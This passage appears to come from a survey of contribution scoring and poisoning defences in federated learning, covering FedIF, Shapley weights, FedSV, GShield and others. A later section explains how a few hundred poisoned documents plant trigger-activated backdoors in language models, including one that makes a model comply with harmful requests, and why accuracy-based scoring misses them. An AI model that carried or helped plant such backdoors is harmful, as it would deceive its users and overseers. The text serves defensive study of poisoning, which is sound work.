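The separate values also resolve the three-client example. In the second situation, clients 1 and 2 each get 1/2 for source A, 1/2 for source B and 0 for source C, while client 3 gets 1 for source C. For any λ, the sum is larger for clients 1 and 3 than for clients 1 and 2. A server that can select only two clients would therefore choose client 3 and either of the others, and the excluded client would have the same data as one of those selected.

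## Weighting or excluding clients in federated training

The organiser of a pooled dataset can recheck a doubtful label before acting on a score. In federated learning, the server has no examples to recheck, and it must combine the clients' updates before the next round can start. To protect the model with scores, it has to turn them into weights or exclusions automatically each round.

In September 2025, Tang and colleagues published FedIF, a method for weighting clients that needs little computation. It scores clients by gradient alignment and gives those with higher scores more weight in the average.

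### One round of FedIF

In the tests, 100 clients hold the training images. In each round, the server picks ten clients at random, and each trains the model for five passes over its own images. The server uses its own validation images to compute h, the validation gradient for the model it sent out.

The server then subtracts each returned model from the one it sent. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so this difference, Δᵢ, points roughly along the client's own gradient. Three formulas turn it into a score:

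$$\Phi_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\cdot h,\qquad \Psi_i=\frac{\Phi_i-\min\Phi}{\max\Phi-\min\Phi},\qquad \Omega_i^{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,\Omega_i^{\text{old}}+\gamma\,\Psi_i$$

The raw score Φᵢ is the gradient alignment, and the scaled score Ψᵢ runs from 0 to 1 within each round. Ωᵢ is a running average that starts at 0 and changes only in rounds where the server selects the client. The constant γ, which was 0.3 on CIFAR-10, sets how much the newest round counts. The server weights each client by its Ωᵢ divided by the sum of the Ωs.

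Suppose a round has four clients and D has bad labels:

| Client | Raw score Φ | Scaled score Ψ | Old Ω | New Ω | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 37% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 27% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 29% |
| D | −0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 7% |

In an equal average D would have 25 percent of the weight. FedIF cuts that to 7 percent. (The published formula divides by the Ωs of all 100 clients, though only ten models go into the average. Taken literally, the weights would add up to far less than 1, so the program presumably divides by the Ωs of the ten.)

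The running average reacts slowly. An honest client that always gets the top scaled score has an Ω of 0.3 after its first selection and 0.66 after its third, so early in training a client's weight depends partly on how often the server has picked it. The delay also helps clients that turn bad. A client with an Ω of 1 that starts sending the worst update in every round still has an Ω of 0.34 after three selections, which take about 30 rounds if the server picks ten of 100 clients per round.

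### Accuracy and running time

Tang and colleagues tested three kinds of bad client. Some trained on randomly flipped labels, some added random noise to every parameter of their trained model, and some trained on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes calculated to make the model misclassify them. The data were moderately uneven, since each client received a random mix of the ten classes.

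The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. "Shapley weights" is an earlier method that sets the weights by Shapley value, and Krum is a defence that keeps only one client's update.

| Bad clients | Plain averaging | Krum | Shapley weights | FedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 47.4 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| 50%, with 50–60% of their labels wrong | 54.0 | 28.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| 70%, with 70–80% of their labels wrong | 44.3 | 26.3 | 49.1 | 51.7 |
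| 60%, adding strong random noise | 36.7 | 46.7 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| 70%, with 70–80% adversarial images | 56.0 | 38.6 | 57.0 | 55.0 |

In the worst case of wrong labels, plain averaging loses about 18 points compared with clean data. FedIF recovers about seven of them, which is useful but still leaves the model much worse than it would be without the bad clients.

Random label flips are also a fairly weak attack. If 75 percent of a client's labels are wrong and the errors spread evenly over nine classes, each wrong class gets about 8 percent of the labels and the right class gets 25 percent. The right label is then three times as common as any other, so even the noisy clients' data contains useful information about the correct labels.

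FedIF does best against random noise, mainly because it scales all updates to the same length before scoring them. Noise on every parameter makes an update very long, but hardly any of that length is along h, so the scaled update gets a raw score near zero. With half of the clients adding strong noise, the full method reached 56 percent accuracy. When Tang and colleagues left out the scaling, accuracy was about 40 percent, the same as for plain averaging.

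FedIF did slightly worse than plain averaging against adversarial images. Tang and colleagues explain that the model learns wrong distinctions from such images, but the direction of the update, which is all FedIF measures, barely changes. It's debatable how hostile clients that train on these images are, though, because training on adversarial images with correct labels is also a standard way to make a model harder to fool.

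On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, the differences were smaller and FedIF did not always perform best. When 60 percent of clients had 60 to 70 percent of their labels wrong, the Shapley weights reached 87.3 percent accuracy, FedIF 85.9 and plain averaging 84.0.

FedIF's clearest advantage is speed. On CIFAR-10, the server took 0.18 seconds per round to score and combine the updates, compared with 91.8 seconds using Shapley weights. That is about 500 times faster, slightly above the paper's figure of "up to 450x". Over 100 rounds, the server would spend 18 seconds on this step instead of two and a half hours. FedIF computes one validation gradient per round and one dot product per client, whereas exact Shapley values for ten clients involve 1,024 groups of clients, counting the empty one.

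The paper also proves an upper limit on the loss after one round. One term in it is

$$\eta^2(L+1)\sum_i p_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2,$$

where η is the step size, pᵢ is client i's weight, δᵢ is the error in its update and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. Giving noisy clients less weight shrinks this term. But the theorem doesn't prove that noisy clients do get less weight. Tang and colleagues argue this separately, on the ground that noisy updates tend to point away from the validation gradient, and the adversarial images are a case where that fails.

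They report the accuracy of the final model but not the weights of individual clients, so readers cannot tell how many honest clients lost weight during training. That would matter a lot if the same scores decided the clients' pay.

### The Shapley weights that FedIF competes with

*ShapleyFL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Shapley-weighted average. In each round, the server computes Shapley values from the clients' updates, as for the federated Shapley value, using accuracy on 2,000 validation images as the utility. It then scales the values to between 0 and 1 and smooths them over time. FedIF kept the scaling and smoothing but replaced the Shapley value with a measure that takes less computation.

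The smoothing reacts faster here because the newest round counts for 70 percent instead of 30. A client that turns bad after a perfect record drops from 1 to 0.09 in two selections. But an honest client also loses most of its weight after one unlucky round.

An extended version selects clients with large weights more often, which speeds up training. It may also take longer to correct a score that is wrongly low, since a client's score can only recover in rounds where the server selects it.

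Sun and colleagues also found a way to estimate the scores with less computation. Scaling the scores from 0 to 1 preserves only the differences between clients, so they estimate those differences directly by swapping one client for another in a random group. With 20 clients and 80 sampled orders, this cut the mean squared error on CIFAR-10 from 0.057 to 0.015. With 400 orders, it cut the error only from 0.0089 to 0.0078. Some of FedIF's speed advantage may therefore depend on how many samples the Shapley method takes.

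Their data were far more uneven than Tang and colleagues' data, because each of the 100 clients held only one or two classes. In one test, half of the training images showed objects that belonged to none of the task's classes, so their labels were wrong. The extended version averaged 58.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 150 rounds, which the paper reports as an improvement of 8.1 percent over plain averaging and 6.3 percent over a median-based defence. The paper doesn't say what share of the clients was bad in the image tests.

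Systematic errors were harder to handle. In another test, the malicious clients changed every label to the next class in the list, so they all introduced the same errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy of every method fell sharply, including the Shapley-weighted ones. Sun and colleagues believe the flipped labels did great damage even with a low weight. In such a case, a server would do better to exclude the malicious clients.

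The most realistic test used skin images from six medical clients, which had between 351 and 9,930 training images each. In every round, two of the six sent distorted updates. With Shapley weights, accuracy averaged over the classes and 25 rounds was 64.2 percent. The paper reports an improvement of 25.1 percent over plain averaging but only 4.4 percent over a simpler method that also uses Shapley values. The largest client has 53 percent of the images, so if the server weighted clients by size and this client was malicious, more than half of every average would come from an attacker. Much of the gain over plain averaging may come simply from ignoring size.

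### Excluding the lowest scorers

Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025), in *FedSV*, go further and leave suspicious clients out of the average. Ghosh, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *History-Aware and Dynamic Client Contribution in Federated Learning*, use Shapley values to find out when a client turned dishonest. Their method is called FLContrib. The tests of the four methods had little in common:

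| Method | Clients | Share of bad clients | How the data differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedIF | 100, ten per round | 50–70% | random mix of classes |
| Shapley weights, photographs | 100, about ten per round | not given | one or two classes each |
| Shapley weights, skin images | 6 | 33% | real medical sources |
| FedSV | 20 | 20–50% | three digits each |
| FLContrib, finding the window | 4 or 8 | 25% | even |

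FedSV estimates every client's Shapley value in each round by sampling orders in which clients join, each paired with its reverse. A client that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so the errors partly cancel. The server smooths the values and then checks for a gap between them. If the clients fall into two groups, it averages only the models of the higher-scoring group. Otherwise it averages all the models. The method therefore doesn't require knowing how many attackers there are.

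The attackers in the reported tests reversed the sign of every weight in their models. This leaves the size of the weights unchanged, so a defence that looks for unusually large updates will miss it. A server that tests the models on real digits should notice easily, because a model with reversed weights is useless. With 40 percent of clients malicious, FedSV kept the loss close to that of training without attackers. At 50 percent (the text's figure; one caption gives 55), it was the only defence that still worked. Otmani and colleagues count a run as a success if accuracy reaches 80 percent of the level without attackers, and FedSV succeeded in every run. They don't report how many attackers the server caught or how many honest clients it dropped.

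The method seems likely to drop honest clients. Its rule for splitting the clients compares how tightly one group and two groups fit the scores, and adds a penalty λ for using two, which was 0 in the experiments. Two groups always fit at least as well as one, so with no penalty the server will split the clients in every round and exclude the lower group, even when all of them are honest. Every experiment had at least four attackers among the 20 clients, so this case never came up. A positive λ would solve the problem, but somebody would have to choose it without knowing how widely honest scores spread.

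FLContrib keeps the whole history of a client's Shapley values instead of a single total. Ghosh and colleagues tested it with four clients, one of which flipped its labels with a probability of 0.5 during a window of several rounds and behaved honestly outside it. They measured utility by the model's loss, so a harmful client's running total rises and diverges from the others' during the window. A statistical procedure estimated when the trend changed. It assigned a probability of 0.91 to the true window, or 0.97 when the client flipped labels with a probability of 0.7. With two dishonest clients among eight, the probability assigned to the true window was 0.82.

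These results are good, but the conditions were easy because the clients had similar data and only the dishonest ones stood out. In a federation of hospitals with different patients, the lines might diverge even if every hospital is honest.

Ghosh and colleagues also group the clients by the shape of their histories. They score the grouping by comparing the set of honest clients with the set of all clients in groups that contain at least one honest client. The score is the number of clients in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 is perfect. But if the method fails completely and puts all clients in one group, the score is still 3/4 with one dishonest client among four, and 7/8 with one among eight. They report that separation improves with more clients and worsens with more dishonest ones, but at least part of that pattern would appear even if the method did nothing. The score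 also does not fall when an honest client ends up in a group of its own, although a server might well mistake that client for an attacker.

A harmful client may not rank last. Pejo and colleagues mainly study clients who manipulate their own scores, but they also ran plain attacks for comparison. With ten clients training ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a client that flipped its labels cut accuracy from 76.75 to 64.68 percent but still ranked eighth. A server that excluded the two lowest-ranked clients would have removed two honest ones and kept the attacker.

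### Defences that do not value contributions

Most defences against poisoning in federated learning work by detecting updates that differ from the rest, or by limiting their effect, rather than by measuring how much each client helped. The simplest form of robust aggregation is the trimmed mean. For every parameter, the server discards the largest and smallest proposed changes and averages the rest. If five clients propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and −9, the ordinary mean is −1.64. After trimming one value from each end, it is about 0.17. If a second client also proposed −9, one of the two values would survive the trimming, so choosing how many values to trim requires a good estimate of the number of attackers. Taking the median for each parameter avoids that choice.

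Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. It picks the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, and a variant called Multi-Krum averages several such updates. In the tests of Tang and colleagues, Krum reached only 47.4 percent on CIFAR-10 when every client was honest, 15 points less than plain averaging. Krum uses one client's update per round and discards the other nine, which is especially wasteful when each client has different classes. It is therefore a fairly weak baseline for FedIF.

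Uneven data can also make robust aggregation exclude honest clients. Otmani and colleagues ran Multi-Krum on the assumption that half of the clients were malicious. It performed worse when 20 percent of clients were actually malicious than when 40 percent were. In the 20 percent case, the attackers happened to hold half of the images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. So few honest clients had those digits that their updates looked like outliers, and Multi-Krum never selected them. The model therefore received almost no training on those three digits.

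All these rules take their idea of a normal update from the clients themselves, so they need an honest majority. Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, try to learn what normal looks like before any attack begins. For the first five, ten or 15 rounds the server assumes that nobody is malicious. It compares the clients' gradients for the last layer of the model by cosine similarity, splits the clients into two groups and treats the larger, denser group as normal. From that group it records the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the similarities. In later rounds it accepts client i only if

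$$\frac{|s_i-\mu|}{\sigma}\le z,$$

where sᵢ is the client's similarity score and z is a fixed threshold.

The tests had 50 clients, 25 of them in each round, with data more uneven than in the FedIF tests. Up to a quarter of the clients were malicious, and each of these relabelled all its examples of one chosen class as another. The table gives the percentage of that class that the final model still classified correctly, with 25 percent of clients malicious and five safe rounds. FLAME is a 2022 defence that filters out anomalous models.

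| Data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic (CIC-Darknet2020) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| Network traffic (CSE-CIC-IDS2018) | 54.0 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 83.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 80.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 86.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

On the second traffic dataset, the models trained with Krum and GShield had almost the same overall F1 score, 0.975 and 0.981, but differed by 30 points on the attacked class. A valuation method that measured only overall performance would have had trouble detecting this attack.

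GShield needs no clean dataset, as Sameera K. M. and colleagues say, but it does need clean opening rounds. In every test the attackers arrived only after this safe period, so the tests cover a patient attacker who behaves well until then. The paper doesn't test an attacker who poisons from the first round, who would help define what counts as normal. A longer safe period did not reliably help. On the first traffic dataset, with 25 percent of clients malicious, the figure fell from 76.8 percent with five safe rounds to 62.3 percent with 15.

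*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) uses no central server. Each participant commits to its update before disclosing it, so nobody can copy another's update. A small committee of other participants then compares the update with those its members already hold, checking the size of the changes in each layer and the direction of the update as a whole. Both checks are necessary because random noise makes an update larger, while reversing its sign changes only its direction. Committee members publish their votes and the numbers behind them, so any participant can recompute the numbers and expose a dishonest vote.

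PoCQ also treats suspicion differently from proof. It temporarily suspends a participant whose update merely looks unusual, because honest participants with uneven data can look unusual too. It permanently removes a participant only on evidence that an honest participant could not have produced, such as a published vote that doesn't match its own numbers. None of the valuation methods above makes this distinction, though it would be easy to add.

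In tests with five kinds of poisoning on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, Abed and colleagues report that PoCQ raised precision, the share of flagged updates that were malicious, by 49 percent over the best earlier serverless system with uneven data and by 206 percent with even data. These gains are relative. Since precision cannot exceed 1, the earlier system's precision with even data must have been below 0.33, so at least two out of three updates it flagged came from honest participants.

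### The clean validation set

FedIF, the Shapley weights, FedSV and FLContrib all assume that the server is honest and has trustworthy labelled data. FLTrust, a 2020 defence not usually counted as data valuation, makes the same assumptions. Its server holds a small clean dataset, trains on it to produce a reference update, and weights each client by the cosine similarity between the client's update and the reference.

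FedIF is nearly the same method. Its raw score is the length of h times the cosine similarity between the client's update and h. The length of h is the same for every client in a round, so it cancels when the server rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, leaving only the cosine similarity. The main differences are that FedIF compares clients with a single gradient instead of a trained update and smooths the scores across rounds. This kind of score can be classed as valuation or as robust aggregation, depending on the paper.

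Unlike trimming and Krum, these methods offer protection when most clients are bad, because the server checks every update against its own clean images and a majority of clients cannot change what counts as a good update. FedSV kept working with half of the clients malicious, and FedIF still helped when 70 percent were noisy.

The experiments gave the server a lot of clean data. For CIFAR-10, both Tang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 test images for validation, while each client had 500 training images on average. The server therefore had four times as much data as a typical client, all correctly labelled, and could have trained on it too. The validation images also came from the same source as the images used to measure final accuracy, so a client that improved accuracy on one set would almost always improve it on the other. The validation set for the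 skin-image test had about 930 images. As Abed and colleagues point out, a hospital federation would struggle to assemble such a set, because patient records can't leave the institutions that hold them. A smaller or older set would be easier to get, but it would cover fewer kinds of patient, and honest hospitals whose patients it left out might score badly.

Even when a server has good validation data, it is unclear whether it gains anything by computing Shapley values. FLTrust would be the natural comparison, since it uses the same kind of data and much less computation, but none of the papers on FedIF, the Shapley weights, FedSV or FLContrib tests against it. The closest evidence is FedIF's comparison with the Shapley weights on CIFAR-10, where a cosine similarity did better in all four tests with wrong labels and took about a five-hundredth of the computation.

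## Backdoors that ordinary accuracy does not reveal

A clean validation set helps a server recognise clients that make the model less accurate, but it offers much less protection against backdoors, which hardly affect accuracy on clean examples. Large language models are especially exposed because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in one.

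### A few hundred documents

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they learn to predict the next token. Souly's team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

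The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase above 50 means noticeably worse text. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant the backdoor, but with 250 or 500, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

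In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1 and 5 percent. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, learned to comply with harmful requests when they came with the trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. For a language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000,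 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these last results:

$$\text{success rate}\approx\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. They warn that other formulas could fit nearly as well, so the exact form means little.

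The experiments cover only simple behaviours, and it remains open whether complex ones need more poison. The team also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Their smaller tests suggest that some would not. Fine-tuning the backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate below 30 percent, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But choosing those examples required knowing what the backdoor did, though not what triggered it.

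### Harm that does not grow with the share

The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of the dataset gives the poisoned share:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, smallest dataset | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million parameters, standard dataset | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

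The share falls by a factor of 43 from the top row to the bottom, yet the attack works about equally well.

This is a problem for any defence that assumes a small contributor can do only a little harm. Suppose an organiser lets no supplier provide more than 1 percent of the text. The cap is 60 million tokens in the smallest dataset, which is 143 times what the attack needs, and 2.6 billion in the largest, which is about 6,200 times what it needs. So the cap gives less protection as the dataset grows. Inspecting only the largest suppliers wouldn't help either, because someone who supplied only the 250 documents would be among the smallest, whose scores are mostly noise.

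The backdoor also seems to need a minimum number of poisoned documents, somewhere between 100 and 250 in these experiments. If two suppliers each add 250, leave-one-out misses both, even if the organiser can measure the backdoor perfectly, because removing one supplier's documents leaves enough for the backdoor to work. The Shapley value does better, assigning half of the blame to each supplier.

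### How a poisoned contribution earns a positive score

Usually the organiser can't measure the backdoor at all. Suppose a supplier has mostly useful data and some poison. Adding its data to a group raises accuracy on ordinary inputs by g and lowers accuracy on inputs with the trigger by d. If a share t of the validation examples contains the trigger, the supplier's marginal contribution is

$$(1-t)\,g-t\,d.$$

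In an ordinary validation set, t is zero, which leaves g, the same value an honest supplier with the same useful data would get. Averaging over joining orders or adding more validation data of the same kind doesn't help, because the trigger is still missing from every measurement.

A backdoor lowers the measured value of a supplier's data only if the validation set contains inputs with the trigger, paired with the answers a sound model would give. The data's marginal contribution is negative only if t, the share of validation examples with the trigger, exceeds g/(g + d), where g is the gain in ordinary accuracy and d is the loss of accuracy on triggered inputs. If the data raises ordinary accuracy by 2 percentage points and lowers accuracy on triggered inputs by 80, t must exceed 2.4 percent, which means at least 49 examples in a validation set of 2,000. The organiser can avoid this problem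 by scoring the triggered examples separately, so that gains on ordinary inputs can't offset the harm.

But the organiser has to know the trigger first, and a close guess may not be enough. One backdoored Llama model refused 93 percent of harmful requests that came with a phrase similar to its trigger. An organiser who knows the trigger phrase can search the training data for it, which is easier than computing any score.

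Results from Souly and colleagues are consistent with the view that ordinary accuracy does not reveal backdoors. They trained Pythia on five poisoned batches followed by 995 clean ones, which weakened the backdoor without removing it. Compared with the original model, accuracy rose on four of eight standard tests, fell on three and stayed the same on one. The average change was less than 0.1 percentage points.

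In one fine-tuning test, the poisoned model even did better. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of science questions (ARC) and one set of questions about everyday physical knowledge (PIQA).

| Test | Original Llama | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 95 | 50 | 75 |
| ARC Challenge | 84 | 41 | 54 |
| PIQA | 76 | 58 | 69 |

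Both fine-tuned models were trained on 1,000 examples, but 100 of the second model's examples were poisoned. The second model complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that carried the trigger. An organiser who used these tests as the utility would conclude that the poisoned examples were worth more than the ordinary ones they replaced. This violates the swap condition that the theorem of Wang and colleagues relies on.

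The comparison is rough, since each test had only 100 questions and the table compares single models. It is also not an exact leave-one-out comparison, because the poisoned dataset, by design, also contained 100 harmful requests with refusals. Souly's team suggest that more varied data may explain the better results, and part of the drop in both models came from trouble answering with a single letter. Still, these scores would not make an organiser suspicious.

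### Clean data that activates a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor instead of diluting it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written these lists in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German words, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for prompts with other names or no name, the resulting model answered in German to 72 percent of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

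Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced at most 4 percent German answers. When the total stayed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers rose from zero with no poison to a peak of 58.7 percent with 30 percent poison, then fell back to zero when all the lists were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so the training can link German with either. It tends to link German with the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

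$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)},$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives about 3 percent for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76 percent after adding the clean ones.

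This creates a problem even for an organiser who can measure the backdoor. Suppose one supplier provides the poisoned lists, an honest supplier provides the clean ones, and the utility is minus the rate of German answers to Michael. Each dataset alone has a utility of 0, and the two together have a utility of −0.72. The Shapley value gives each supplier −0.36, and leave-one-out gives each −0.72. The symmetry axiom requires equal scores here. If the organiser instead tests each supplier's data alone, both datasets look harmless.

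The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where clean digits raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8 to 60.5 percent on kinds of digit that were never poisoned. But the effect is not universal. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the German answers, and another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. The other experiments fine-tuned two small language models, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs in large-scale training.

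### Backdoored images that valuation finds

The best evidence for valuation comes from images. Just and colleagues tested their distance score, LAVA, on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor in 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, each marked with a small square and labelled "airplane". The 20 percent of images that LAVA removed first included at least 80 percent of the poisoned ones. In a test on German traffic signs with 1,764 poisoned images, the 5,000 images with the lowest LAVA scores included all of the poisoned ones. Finding them all with KNN Shapley required about 11,000 images.

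The defender had 10,000 clean images but did not know the trigger and had no examples of the bad behaviour. LAVA worked because the poisoned images had the wrong labels. A picture of a horse labelled as an airplane looks unlike the clean airplanes and has a different label from the clean horses, so it is far from both.

A version of TracIn that uses the loss on clean validation images was also much better than most of the other methods, despite the argument that clean validation data can't reveal a backdoor. TracIn scores single images, and training on a horse labelled "airplane" probably makes the model worse at recognising ordinary horses, at least until it has learned to rely on the square. The training record still shows which images had this effect, even if the finished model recognises horses perfectly well. A utility based on the finished model's accuracy misses this, and a supplier's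 total score may miss it too if the supplier's other images are good.

Removing the poison also discards a lot of clean data. Removing 20 percent of CIFAR-10 means removing 10,000 images. If exactly 2,000 of those are poisoned, the organiser loses 8,000 clean images and still keeps 500 poisoned ones. In a harder test, Just and colleagues blended a picture of a cat into 50 pictures of frogs and left the labels correct, so that the model would mistake that one cat for a frog. Finding 40 of the 50 meant removing 11,000 images, more than 99 percent of them clean. The other methods did far worse.

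In that test the poison made up 0.1 percent of the data, about 600 times the share of poison in the largest language dataset. Just's team acknowledge that LAVA could be vulnerable to poison designed to resemble clean data, and they leave its use on language to future work. The clean images are less of an obstacle, since labelling 10,000 of them would cost $120 at the crowdsourcing price the team quote.

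### Tracing poison in language models

Most methods for language models start from an example of the bad behaviour and trace it back to the training data. If a user reports a harmful answer, the developer can compute influence scores for that answer instead of for a clean validation set.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tests this on fine-tuned models. Given an answer obtained by triggering the backdoor, the method should rank the training examples with the same trigger highest. Influence functions did this well with a single trigger, but their accuracy dropped significantly as the number of different triggers grew. RepSim, a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts, held up better. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that standard influence functions fail to identify poisoned training examples accurately in deep networks,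 so it proposes a modified method, which also starts from an affected test example.

*SCOUT* (2025) doesn't require an example of the attack or knowledge of the trigger. It trains a temporary model and measures how strongly each token in the training set pushes predictions towards a target class, the label that the attacker wants. Tokens with unusually strong and consistent effects are possible triggers. If the target class is unknown, the defender presumably has to repeat the search for each class. The method scores tokens instead of contributors, though an organiser who found a suspicious token could look up who had supplied it. It is hard to see how the method would apply to a model that writes free text, which has no fixed list of classes.

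In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made tracing fast enough for large fine-tuning datasets. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and stores them in compressed form. It processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Most of the team work at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data.

They tested it on an effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The dataset had 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching secure ones. The defender had harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and scored each training example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of those answers. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. There was no trigger, so the test covers hidden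 harm in general rather than backdoors specifically. According to Reddy and colleagues, two other gradient-based filters, GraCeFul (2025) and GradSentry (2026), do target backdoors, but only those with an explicit trigger and a fixed response.

The table shows what the defender had in each test.

| Method | Did the defender know the trigger? | Did the defender have examples of the bad behaviour? |
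|---|---|---|
| LAVA, TracIn on clean images | No | No, but 10,000 clean images |
| Influence functions, RepSim | Yes, as part of the example | Yes |
| *Delta-Influence* | Only as part of an affected example | Yes |
| *SCOUT* | No | No |
| SimpleLoRIF | There was no trigger | Yes |

Methods that need an example of the bad behaviour can help investigate an attack, but they can't protect a model from a backdoor nobody has noticed. A developer can partly get around this by choosing a kind of harm in advance. Reddy's team did so with 43,469 unsafe answers from a public dataset, and removed the 20 percent of their fine-tuning data that matched them most closely. On a small Qwen model, this reduced the success rate of one automated attack on its safety training from 47.7 to 37 percent. Filtering with a language model that judged the content of each example left the rate at 47.3 percent. However,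 the fine-tuning data contained no planted examples, and the team's filter discarded about 188,000 examples.

As with careless annotators, averaging lets even a weak score identify a supplier whose data are all bad. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.604 means that insecure code scores about 0.37 standard deviations higher than secure code on average. If one supplier sent 6,000 insecure examples and another sent 6,000 otherwise similar secure ones, their average scores would differ by about 20 standard errors. If the first supplier instead mixed 250 insecure examples into 5,750 secure ones, the difference would be less than one standard error, too small to give an organiser comparing the averages a reason to suspect that supplier.

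## Scoring hundreds or thousands of contributors

A supplier of 6,000 bad examples may stand out by its average score, but in a large training effort a single contributor may supply a thousandth of the data or less. Adding contributors makes valuation harder because there are far more groups of contributors than the organiser could ever measure, and because each contributor's effect on the model shrinks until it may be smaller than the measurement error. Researchers have found good ways to reduce the computation, but these don't make a contributor's effect larger.

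### Sampling instead of measuring every group

A hundred contributors form about 10³⁰ groups, and for a thousand the number of groups has 302 digits. The organiser can instead sample joining orders, as Ghorbani and Zou did for single examples. Jia and colleagues give the number of orders that guarantees a chosen precision:

$$m=\frac{2r^2N}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Here N is the number of contributors and r is the range of the utility, which is 1 for accuracy. ε is the allowed limit on the square root of the sum of the scores' squared errors, and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. Suppose the scores of 1,000 contributors add up to an accuracy of 0.80, so the average score is 0.0008, and the organiser wants a typical error of 0.0004 per score with 95 percent confidence. The formula gives about 130 million orders, with 1,000 measurements in each.

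This guarantee covers the worst case, in which adding any contributor could raise or lower accuracy by its full range. In practice, contributors added late usually change accuracy very little. If a contributor raises accuracy by 0.5 when added first and has almost no effect later, about 6,000 orders give similar precision. Those orders still require six million measurements, each of which needs a newly trained model or, in federated learning, a new mixture of updates.

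Jia and colleagues reduce the number of measurements by using each one to help score every contributor. Their method, group testing, draws random groups of contributors, measures each group's utility and uses the results to estimate the differences in score between members and non-members. It then looks for scores that fit these differences and add up to the total utility. For N contributors, the number of measurements grows in proportion to N(ln N)² instead of N² ln N. With 1,000 contributors, that is about 145 times fewer measurements, ignoring constant factors.

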